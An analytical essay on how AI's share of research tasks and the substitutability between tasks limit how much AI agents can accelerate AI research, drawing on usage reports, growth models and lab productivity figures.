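The best-known attempt to measure automation and augmentation is Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation: "directive", where the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and "feedback loop", where the user sends Claude's work back for changes. The other three count as augmentation: "task iteration", where the user and Claude refine something together; "validation", where Claude gives feedback on the user's work; and "learning", where Claude explains something.

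*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that augmentation made up 56% of conversations on Claude's consumer website in January 2025 and automation 41%. By August automation led by 49% to 47%, but in November augmentation was ahead again, by 52% to 45%. PPC Land reports that augmentation's share was 53% in February 2026. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively. They still see a slow underlying trend toward automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January.

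In Anthropic's September 2025 report, 77% of use by businesses that connect Claude to their own software was automation, compared with about half of use on the website. Anthropic (2026) then found that automation among these businesses fell sharply in February. PPC Land attributes the drop to a shift in how workflows are classified. This is plausible because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a job into many smaller requests, which Anthropic's classifier labels as distinct tasks. Anthropic mentions this to explain a different result, but it could easily affect the balance between automation and augmentation too.

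The label also depends on which product people use. Anthropic (2026) reports that producing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of discussion on the chat products but a single human prompt in Claude Code. The chat conversation would probably count as augmentation and the Claude Code session as automation, though both produce a blog post.

Anthropic's labels don't match those in the chaining model. Someone who asks Claude to translate a document and then checks the translation has automated the task by Anthropic's definition, because there was little discussion. Demirer and colleagues would call the same step augmented, because a person checked it. They use Anthropic's data in their tests, but those tests mostly depend only on whether AI did a step, so the mismatch probably has little effect on the results.

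The classification describes what happens in a conversation, not what would have happened without it. A student who asks Claude to explain a theorem counts as augmented, even if the explanation replaces a paid tutor. A researcher who hands over an analysis that nobody would otherwise have done counts as automating it, although no one has lost work. Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't always clear how conversations correspond to real-world changes. The shares are useful evidence of how much people delegate, but not of whether AI replaces them.

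### What a fixed list can tell us

Acemoglu and Restrepo, who helped develop the task view, give the best reason to keep the distinction. They argue that, for a fixed list of tasks, moving tasks from people to machines affects wages and labor's share of income differently from making people better at the tasks they keep.

Suppose people do tasks that receive 60% of all spending and machines do the rest. Suppose also that each task's share of spending is fixed, as it is when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. If people become twice as good at their tasks, they still receive 60%, and wages rise in proportion to output. If machines instead take over human tasks that receive 10% of all spending, people's share falls to 50%, and wages fall unless output rises by at least 20%. With a different elasticity, making people more productive would also change their share, but the two kinds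 of change would still have different effects.

There is evidence that the difference matters outside the model. Historical research cited by Anthropic found that employment and wages fell in exposed occupations after technologies that automate their tasks appeared in patents. Goldfarb and colleagues could reply that other workers may have gained. But if automation, measured with a fixed list of tasks, predicts lower wages for the people who used to do those tasks, the label is informative about those people.

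The prediction still depends on the list. Suppose the lab in the table originally spent money only on people, in proportion to the hours each task took. An economist who used the twelve-task list and assumed an elasticity of 1 would expect labor's share to fall from 100% to 62.5%, because machines now do five of the tasks. An economist who used the three-task list would conclude that the researcher had become better at two tasks, and would expect the share to stay at 100%. The lab's accounts would show which prediction was closer. If the lab now pays $500 for AI and $2,500 for the researcher, labor's share is 83% under either list.

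Some task lists are therefore better than others, and we can test them against spending and wages. The twelve-task list suits the example better, because the three-task list includes tasks the researcher and the agent share, which the task view doesn't allow. But if we divide tasks until nobody shares them, almost everything a machine does counts as automation. Augmentation would then mean mainly changes to the person, such as training. This is close to the formal equivalence between the two in some models.

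Research may also be impossible to divide that finely. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, find that scientists who use ChatGPT ask for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. Even within the same task, they do so more often when a request needs more expertise.

The list of tasks also doesn't stay fixed for long. Employers regroup steps into new tasks as AI improves, and people take on tasks that didn't exist before. Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework allows for new tasks, but someone has to notice them and add them to the list. People at Anthropic now spend part of the week monitoring AI agents, a task that would be missing from a list made before those agents existed.

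## How do coverage and substitutability set the speed-up?

In the imaginary week of twelve tasks, an AI agent took over 15 of a researcher's 40 hours, a task coverage of 37.5%. If the researcher uses the freed time for more projects of the same kind, each project needs 25 hours of human work instead of 40, so output rises by a factor of 1.6. This calculation uses only coverage, and it assumes that the agent can keep up with the extra projects and that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before. Tadepalli drops both assumptions and derives a formula in which research output also depends on the amount of AI labor and how well one task can make up for another.

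Like that calculation, the formula needs a list fine enough that people and AI don't share tasks.

### Building the formula

Suppose research consists of a very large number of small tasks, numbered by i from 0 to 1, and that r(i) is the amount of work that goes into task i. Research capacity R combines them all:

R = [∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

R is a kind of average of the amounts of work the tasks get. If half the tasks get 1 unit of work and half get 9, the ordinary average is 5. At σ = 0.5 the exponent inside the brackets is −1, which makes R the harmonic mean, 1.8. At σ = 0, R is the smallest amount, 1. The lower the elasticity of substitution, the more the tasks that get the least work limit R.

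A lab has L researchers. Without AI it does best to spread them evenly, so each task gets L units of work and R equals L. Now the lab adds AI that supplies X researcher equivalents of work but can do only a share α of the tasks. On those tasks human and AI work simply add up. If AI labor is plentiful, the lab should leave the covered tasks entirely to AI and move everyone to the others. Each covered task then gets X/α units and each remaining task gets L/(1−α):

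R = [α(X/α)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)(L/(1−α))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Collecting the powers of α and 1−α gives Tadepalli's formula for research capacity:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

It holds as long as the covered tasks get at least as much work as the others, which means that α is no larger than X/(L+X). If α is larger, AI labor alone would give the covered tasks less work than the others, so the lab moves some people back to them until every task gets the same amount. Capacity is then L + X, and AI acts like extra staff, because each researcher equivalent adds the same capacity as another researcher would.

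### The ceiling

To find the most that AI can contribute at a given coverage, let X grow without limit. When σ is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the AI term shrinks to zero and only the human term is left:

Ceiling = [(1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table gives this ceiling as a multiple of what the lab could do without AI. The last column shows what happens when AI labor is limited.

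| Coverage | Ceiling, σ = 0 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Capacity, σ = 0.5, with 10 AI researcher equivalents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 11 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 11 |

At 90% coverage, people concentrate on the remaining tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much of their work. When σ is 0, the speed-up is therefore tenfold. When σ is 0.5, it is a hundredfold, because an abundance of covered work partly makes up for the scarcity of the rest. For example, a lab that can run experiments for almost nothing might run many more of them per hypothesis, and so learn more from each hypothesis a person thinks of.

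Benjamin Jones derives the same expression from a research budget, with coverage replaced by the share of spending that goes to machines. About a third of R&D spending goes to things other than labor. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, and σ were 0.5, research would go 2.25 times as fast per dollar. If machines also did a quarter of the work people now do, the limit would be 4 times, and if they did 90% of it, the limit would be 225 times. The last figure is 2.25 times the table's 100 because the machines that labs already use also become infinitely productive.

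### Amdahl's law

The σ = 0 column is Amdahl's law, a 1967 rule about computing. If a tenth of a program's running time goes to steps that nobody can speed up, the program can run at most ten times as fast, however fast the rest becomes. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the rule to a research project in which reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of the time. Making those tasks 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

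Blekhman counts calendar time, which includes waiting for peer reviewers, while coverage is measured in hours of human work. If half of a project's calendar time is waiting, AI labor can at most double the speed of that project, but the lab might still complete ten times as many projects by running them in parallel.

Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0, so the ceiling of 10 at 90% coverage is the one that matches it. Jones describes the law as a harmonic mean, which would seem to make σ equal to 0.5, but the law averages speeds, whereas R averages the amounts of work that go into tasks. The times that a program spends on its parts add up, so its overall speed is the harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. Similarly, when every project needs a fixed amount of each task (σ = 0) and a researcher moves from one task to the next, the number of projects finished per year is the harmonic mean of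 the researcher's speeds.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law of 1988, which is based on the observation that people with a faster computer may take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. Researchers with statistical software do this too, and setting σ above 0 is one way to allow for it. The paper also treats the novel part of a job like the slow steps in Amdahl's law, and argues that better AI won't remove it. This claim, that the uncovered share (1−α) stays well above zero, matters more than the choice between the two laws. Tadepalli assumes instead that the uncovered share keeps shrinking as AI improves.

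### When AI labor is scarce

The ceiling is easy to mistake for a forecast. Take 90% coverage, σ = 0.5, one researcher and 10 researcher equivalents of AI. The formula becomes

R = 1 / (0.9²/10 + 0.1²/1) = 1/0.091 ≈ 11

which is nowhere near the ceiling of 100. Capacity can never exceed L + X, the total amount of labor, and here that is 11. To reach even half the ceiling, the lab would need 81 researcher equivalents for each person, and to reach 90% of it, 729.

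When AI labor is this scarce, the elasticity hardly matters. At σ = 0 the same lab would get a gain of 10 instead of 11, even though the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% also makes little difference, taking the gain from just under 11 to exactly 11. Disagreements about σ or the last few percent of tasks may therefore have no practical importance until AI labor is much more abundant.

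Even when AI labor is plentiful, modest coverage limits the speed-up. Chan and colleagues' estimate of what one developer's hardware could sustain implies very roughly 1,000 AI researchers for every human one, once AI matches expert researchers. At σ = 0.5, that much AI labor would raise capacity about fourfold if it covered half of the tasks, and about 93-fold if it covered 90%.

Jones finds a similar trade-off in his own model. In his example, if machines took over every research task but were no better at them than today's machines are at the tasks they already do, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. For a tenfold acceleration at σ = 0.5, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over about half of the tasks people now do. If they took over 60%, they would need to be around 100 times as productive as now, and if they took over 80%, around 10 times.

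### A calculator and an agent on one curve

The formula does not distinguish tools from workers. It describes both a calculator and an AI agent, with different values of α and X. A calculator has tiny coverage and practically unlimited labor. If arithmetic once took 5% of research time, even a perfect calculator could raise research capacity by only 5% at σ = 0, or 11% at σ = 0.5. An AI agent that covers half of the tasks could double capacity at σ = 0, or quadruple it at σ = 0.5.

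This may explain why earlier tools had so little visible effect on the growth figures. Jones points out that computers made the matrix calculations in economics enormously faster but sped up economics itself far less. He sees AlphaFold similarly, as an enormous improvement at a narrow set of the tasks involved in designing drugs.

Each additional percentage point of coverage, though, raises the ceiling on the speed-up by more than the one before. Every halving of the uncovered share multiplies the ceiling by the same factor, which is 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5. Going from 98% to 99% coverage therefore multiplies the ceiling by as much as going from zero to 50%. Someone who extrapolates from calculators and compilers could be right that AI is more of the same thing and still badly underestimate what happens at high coverage.

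The speed-up has a ceiling at any coverage below 100%. At 100%, the smooth curve ends and the ceiling disappears, although capacity still can't exceed the total amount of labor.

### Substitutes within a task, complements across tasks

As in the model by Jones and Tonetti, AI and people are perfect substitutes within a covered task, but the tasks are complements. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, and AI covers 90% of the tasks and supplies 10,000 researcher equivalents, again at σ = 0.5. People are now the scarce input, so hiring one more researcher adds about 30 times as much capacity as it did before AI. Adding one more researcher equivalent of AI adds about a quarter as much as hiring a researcher did before AI.

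In this lab, AI assistance replaces researchers within the covered tasks and also raises their value to research as a whole. Much of the tool-or-labor argument seems to arise because one side looks only at the covered tasks and the other looks at all of research.

Perfect substitution within a task is a strong assumption. *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* (Gans, 2025) uses a more general model with two elasticities, one between machines and people within a task and another between tasks. Tadepalli's model is the case where the elasticity within a task is infinite. Gans's example of a letter suggests why it may be finite. ChatGPT writes the letter, but a person writes the prompt and decides whether to send the result. If those steps were listed as separate tasks, the elasticity between tasks would be enough.

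### When replacing people is the same as augmenting them

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out something surprising about models of this kind. We can move the coverage terms inside the powers and write research capacity as

R = [(BX)^((σ−1)/σ) + (CL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where B = α^(−1/(1−σ)) and C = (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). C multiplies the number of researchers, exactly as if each of them had become C times as productive. B does the same for AI labor. When AI takes over more tasks, C rises and B falls, as long as σ is below 1. Automating a task is thus formally the same as making people more productive while making AI labor less productive.

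This is because automation concentrates people on fewer tasks, so each one gets more of their attention, and it spreads the same AI labor over more tasks. The product CL is also the ceiling from the table, so we can interpret the ceiling as the size of the workforce after counting the boost each person gets from having fewer tasks to do.

Suppose coverage rises from 50% to 60% at σ = 0.5, in a lab with 10 researcher equivalents of AI per person. Capacity rises from 3.6 to 5.1 times what it would be without AI. It would rise by the same amount if coverage stayed at 50% while the researchers became 56% more productive and the AI 31% less productive. An observer who saw only the inputs and the output could not tell which had happened.

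This weakens but does not abolish the distinction that Acemoglu and Restrepo draw between moving tasks to machines and making people better at the tasks they keep. Making people better raises C and leaves B unchanged. The difference matters less to total output as AI labor becomes more abundant. With only 2 AI researcher equivalents per person, replacing people at another tenth of the tasks, which raises coverage from 50% to 60%, brings capacity to 2.9, whereas making the human researchers 56% more productive brings it to 3.5. With 1,000 per person, both bring it to 6.24.

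It can still matter to people whose whole job was the covered tasks, because the formula treats all researchers as interchangeable.

### If one task can make up for another

Everything about ceilings depends on σ being below 1. At exactly 1, R becomes a geometric mean:

R = (X/α)^α (L/(1−α))^(1−α)

R now rises without limit as X does. At 50% coverage, every hundredfold increase in AI labor multiplies capacity by ten. A lab without people would still produce nothing, but a fixed number of people can support any amount of research if there is enough AI.

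Growth can still be slow without a ceiling. At 5% coverage, multiplying machine labor by 100 million, roughly the improvement in computers since the early 1970s, raises capacity only 2.5-fold. This weakens Jones's argument that σ must be low because enormous gains in calculation did not make research explode. If calculation was a small enough share of research, that history would be unsurprising even at σ = 1. The history is stronger evidence against values well above 1.

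When σ is above 1, tasks are substitutes, and a lab could in principle do without the uncovered ones. With σ = 2, only 10% coverage and 100 researcher equivalents of AI per person, capacity is 17 times what it would be without AI. Once AI labor is very abundant, capacity grows in proportion to it. The result about augmentation also reverses, so automation raises B and lowers C. People who forecast research by adding AI systems to the headcount, without asking what the systems can do, are in effect assuming either complete coverage or σ above 1. No one has estimated σ for AI research tasks directly, and the nearest estimates, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), range from about zero to 2.6.

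### What the formula leaves out

A task in this model is either covered or not, a division that Aghion and colleagues call "stark" in their own version. In practice, people often have to check AI's work. Suppose AI covers 90% of research hours, but checking takes a tenth of the time the work used to take. Then people still work 19% of the original hours, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 100 to about 28. Jones suggests a less rigid approach in which machines can attempt every task but are very bad at many of them, and coverage is the share of tasks they do more cheaply than people. Coverage would then rise whenever AI became cheaper, even if its abilities stayed the same.

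The model also treats better work on a covered task as more work. Tadepalli objects to standard growth models because they imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Dividing research into tasks removes that implication for research as a whole, but not within each task. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the formula only as a larger X, and a large X on one task among many has little effect on the overall speed-up.

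All tasks have equal weight, though choosing a question may matter more than formatting references. Researchers presumably take such differences into account when they divide their time. If they divide it well, a short calculation shows that the ceiling depends only on the share of hours that people must keep, even if some tasks are much more important than others. Coverage therefore weights tasks by hours instead of counting them.

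Current working hours may be a misleading measure of the human share. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that published estimates of this share come from how people spend their time now, not from the least human time the work could require. At high coverage, a small error in the share greatly changes the ceiling on the speed-up. If people turn out to need 5% of the hours instead of 10%, the ceiling doubles at σ = 0 and quadruples at σ = 0.5.

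Another assumption is that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. If people who used to write code can't design experiments and stay idle instead, no extra people work on the tasks that AI can't do. At 90% coverage, the ceiling on the speed-up then drops from 100 to 10 when σ = 0.5, and there is no speed-up when σ = 0.

For AI research, the most serious omission is probably the computing power that experiments need. X comes from the chips that run AI systems as researchers, and nothing represents the chips that train the models under study. Tadepalli acknowledges this and names experimental computing as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If every result needed a fixed amount of it, and a company was already using all it had, AI labor could not increase the number of results at any level of coverage. In one of Jones's examples, AI performs only half of the work that machines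 do, and other equipment, such as telescopes and buildings, stays as it is. The gain from infinitely productive AI then falls from 2.25-fold to 1.44-fold.

Finally, R measures the input to discovery, not discovery itself. Tadepalli assumes that progress depends on R raised to a power λ between 0 and 1, since researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. If λ were 0.5, an elevenfold gain in research capacity would speed up progress by a factor of 3.3 at first, and by less later if ideas became harder to find.

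## How much of AI research can AI do now?

To work out how much AI can speed up AI research, we need to know its task coverage, which is the share of research hours spent on tasks AI can do without a person. AI companies publish many similar-looking percentages, but they measure shares of lines of code, of tasks researchers chose to delegate, or of staff time. Most of these could be high while coverage is low.

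### Code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase) as of May. Before February 2025 the figure was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

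Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. Even if Claude writes all 800, it has replaced only 100 lines of human work, and the other 700 are extra. Some of those may be wordier code for the same features, but some do work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes what work a company does.

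Google DeepMind counts code changes instead of lines. In October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI made the remaining 12% or so alone. The gap between Anthropic's 80% and this 12% is weak evidence of which company has automated more, because engineers at Anthropic direct and review much of what Claude writes. A change credited to Claude there might count as human-steered at Google DeepMind.

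Neither figure measures the share of hours that AI covers, even for coding. A change that needed one sentence of guidance counts towards the 88% the same as one that a person mostly wrote. If all changes are the same size, and steering one takes a tenth of the time that writing it used to take, AI has replaced about 91% of the hours people spent coding, even though it makes only 12% of the changes alone.

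### Agent hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) compares how long agents run with how long people work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked.

An agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's, even though counting AI's work in workdays makes it sound like labor. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. By contrast, Anthropic describes an agent that took about two hours to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing, which would normally have taken a person two to three days.

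Even a perfect conversion into researcher equivalents would measure the supply of AI labor, not the range of research tasks it covers, since a thousand agents could all be doing the same kind of task. That supply is growing quickly. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the figure at $2,400.

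### Tasks that researchers delegate

Success rates on delegated tasks are a better measure, because they show whether agents can finish the work. OpenAI estimated in its November report that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates differed widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing model-serving code, which Udinmwen (2026) describes as complex inference coding in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

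Agents usually needed human help with longer tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully during the previous six months.

Anthropic reports a higher success rate, 76% in May on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. "Open-ended" means the engineer gave no clear specification and wasn't sure what the answer would look like, so these tasks may be shorter than OpenAI's. Claude also judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The 76% and 46% figures therefore don't show that Anthropic's agents are better.

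The bigger difficulty is that researchers decide what to delegate. If they delegate tasks that take up 40% of their hours, and agents complete half of that work, agents cover 20% of research, not 50%. Researchers presumably delegate the tasks they expect to go well, so the success rate on a random task would be lower. OpenAI's September figures also leave out tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine, and agents probably do worse on those.

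Selection can also hide progress, because researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and the success rate may stay flat while coverage rises. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a related problem in its experiments, which let developers use AI on some tasks but not others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The experiments therefore missed tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably underestimated its effect.

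### Staff time and lists of tasks

Estimating coverage directly would require listing every task in AI research, with the hours each takes, and judging how much of each AI can do. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic come closest, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). According to Tadepalli, they divided Anthropic's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The total includes work that nobody delegates to AI, and an extra thousand lines of code makes no difference unless it changes how staff spend their time.

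Their weights could still be misleading, because coverage should use the hours people would need without AI, and staff spend less time on a task once AI takes it over. Coverage was 37.5% in the imaginary week of twelve tasks, but a survey of staff time afterwards would put it near zero, because staff would have spent almost no hours on the tasks AI had taken over. Anthropic published only aggregate shares, not the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't correct for this or check whether the ratings are generous.

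Epoch AI, a research group, has published a list of its own, inspired by the O*NET database of occupations. It divides AI research and development into six phases:

- deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training and evaluations, along with the hardware
- analyzing experiments, models and outside work
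- communicating findings, feedback and decisions

OpenAI used this list to sort the output of its coding agents, measured in tokens (the word fragments that models write). Output grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, while technical help and monitoring runs also increased notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

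Token counts are a poor measure of the hours a task takes. A researcher might spend an afternoon deciding which of two projects gets the computing power, then write one paragraph about it. Planning's small share of tokens therefore suggests that researchers rarely ask AI to do it, but doesn't show that planning is a small share of research or that AI can't do it.

The growth in technical help is easier to interpret because OpenAI can see what happened to the people who used to give it. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding sessions and now works on other improvements. Agents took over this task from people, even if the researchers think of the agents as tools.

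Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step in research. Its staff found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took a detour. They showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

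Agents have also run a whole project. Anthropic gave a group of them an open problem in AI safety, how to get a strong model to perform well when only a weaker model supervises it. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents did nearly all of this project's tasks, but problems with a clear score are probably among the easiest to hand over.

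| Figure | What it counts | Main problem as a measure of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 80% written by Claude | Lines of code merged | Includes code nobody would have written before, and leaves out other work |
| Google DeepMind: 12% made without a person | Code changes | A sentence of guidance counts as much as writing most of the change |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Running time | Measures how much AI works, not how many tasks it can do |
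| OpenAI: 46% completed unaided | Two-to-four-hour tasks given to agents | Researchers choose which tasks to give |
| Anthropic: ratings of 378 categories | Staff time | Automated tasks lose weight as staff stop doing them |

### From time horizon to coverage

Tadepalli uses the length of tasks in place of the missing list. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements, which mostly involve software. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

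To convert a horizon into coverage, Tadepalli makes four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a research task is the time an expert needs to do it.
2. A model can do every task up to its horizon and no task beyond it.
3. Each task counts in proportion to its hours, so coverage is the share of all research hours in tasks no longer than the horizon.
4. Above some length h₀, the share of hours in longer tasks follows a Pareto distribution, which means it falls by the same fraction with every doubling of length.

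If S is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, and h is the horizon, the share of research that people must still do is

1 − α = S(h/h₀)^(−k)

The exponent k measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Every doubling of the horizon multiplies the human share by 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, which gives a factor of 0.4, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people had to do half of all research hours today, they would have to do 20% after one doubling and 8% after two. At the current pace METR measures, that would take about seven months.

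The estimate of k relies on few tasks. Tadepalli starts with 96 tasks that METR had timed people doing, but fits the curve only to the 15 that took longer than four hours. Including tasks from one hour up lowers k to 0.52, which means each doubling automates only 30% of what remains. Data on real issues in open-source software give a k of 1.87, which raises that share to 73%. No task in the main sample took longer than 18.5 hours, but research projects can last months. METR (2026) says that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January release, and used estimates for the rest. METR also built these tasks to test models, so there is no particular reason to expect their lengths to match those of tasks in AI research.

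The horizon itself is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty is less of a problem for Tadepalli, who needs only the rate at which the human share shrinks, than for anyone who wants to know coverage today.

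Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in Tadepalli's sample. Putting that share and a 27-hour horizon into the formula gives a coverage of 94%, which leaves people with 6% of the work. With k at 0.52, people would keep 27%.

OpenAI's figures imply a much shorter horizon on the tasks its researchers delegate. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work. Under that model, completing 23% of three-hour tasks in March implies a horizon of about 1.4 hours, and completing 46% in October implies about 2.7 hours. A horizon below four hours means coverage below 26%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the maximum speed-up would be about 270 times at 94% coverage and less than 2 times at 26%.

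The horizon on OpenAI's tasks also doubled only once in seven months, while at METR's pace it would have doubled almost twice. Researchers may have delegated harder tasks over time, which would hide some of the progress. But METR's tasks also favor AI more than research does, because they are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. METR timed people who were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code and might need less time for the same work, which alone would make METR's horizons longer.

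The second assumption, that only task length matters, looks the weakest. If it held, agents would do about as well at monitoring runs as at writing inference code when the tasks took equally long. METR's newer tests also suggest that judgment is difficult for models in a way that task length doesn't measure. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. If a tenth of research hours went to judgments that AI couldn't make, AI could cover at most 90% of those hours, however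 long its time horizon became.

### Why more code has brought disputed gains in pace

Google DeepMind looked for faster improvement in AI models in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up, though we might expect a large one if AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organizational investment.

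METR found a speed-up at Anthropic after a small team spent eleven weeks with access to internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on an index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so we can't check this guess.

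Anthropic's public account was more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the company's document. The difference is small compared with the range from 1.1 to 2.9.

The pace of research may grow more slowly than the amount of code, partly because coding is only part of research. By Amdahl's law, if coding took half of researchers' hours, even instant code could only double their output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that in that case engineers would have had no use for eight times as much code. Kwa concludes that Anthropic's coding agents must have made its researchers more than twice as productive under any standard economic model, though others at METR disagree.

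The argument requires the new code to be as valuable as the old. One commenter on Kwa's analysis says that when code is easy to produce, a team can test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. This seems like a serious problem for the argument, since people do more of anything that becomes nearly effortless, including things that are barely worth doing. Anthropic also says that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that reviewing code has become a bottleneck. METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

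Researchers' own estimates don't settle how much AI increases their output. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median estimates were that AI multiplied respondents' speed by three but the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) had already given little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because of the survey's sample size and question framing.

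Even a large gain in researchers' productivity may barely change the pace at which models improve. Models improve because of better algorithms and because companies train them with more computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labor, and if the two matter equally, speeding up labor by some factor speeds up algorithmic progress only by the square root of that factor. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra concludes that labor would have to be roughly four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace, and maybe ten times by now, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up.

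By the same arithmetic, if AI doubled the speed of research labor, better algorithms would arrive about 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress would speed up by only 20% to 30%. An index that depends on a handful of new models a year could easily fail to show that increase. Google DeepMind's researchers may therefore be getting much more done than the steady trend suggests.

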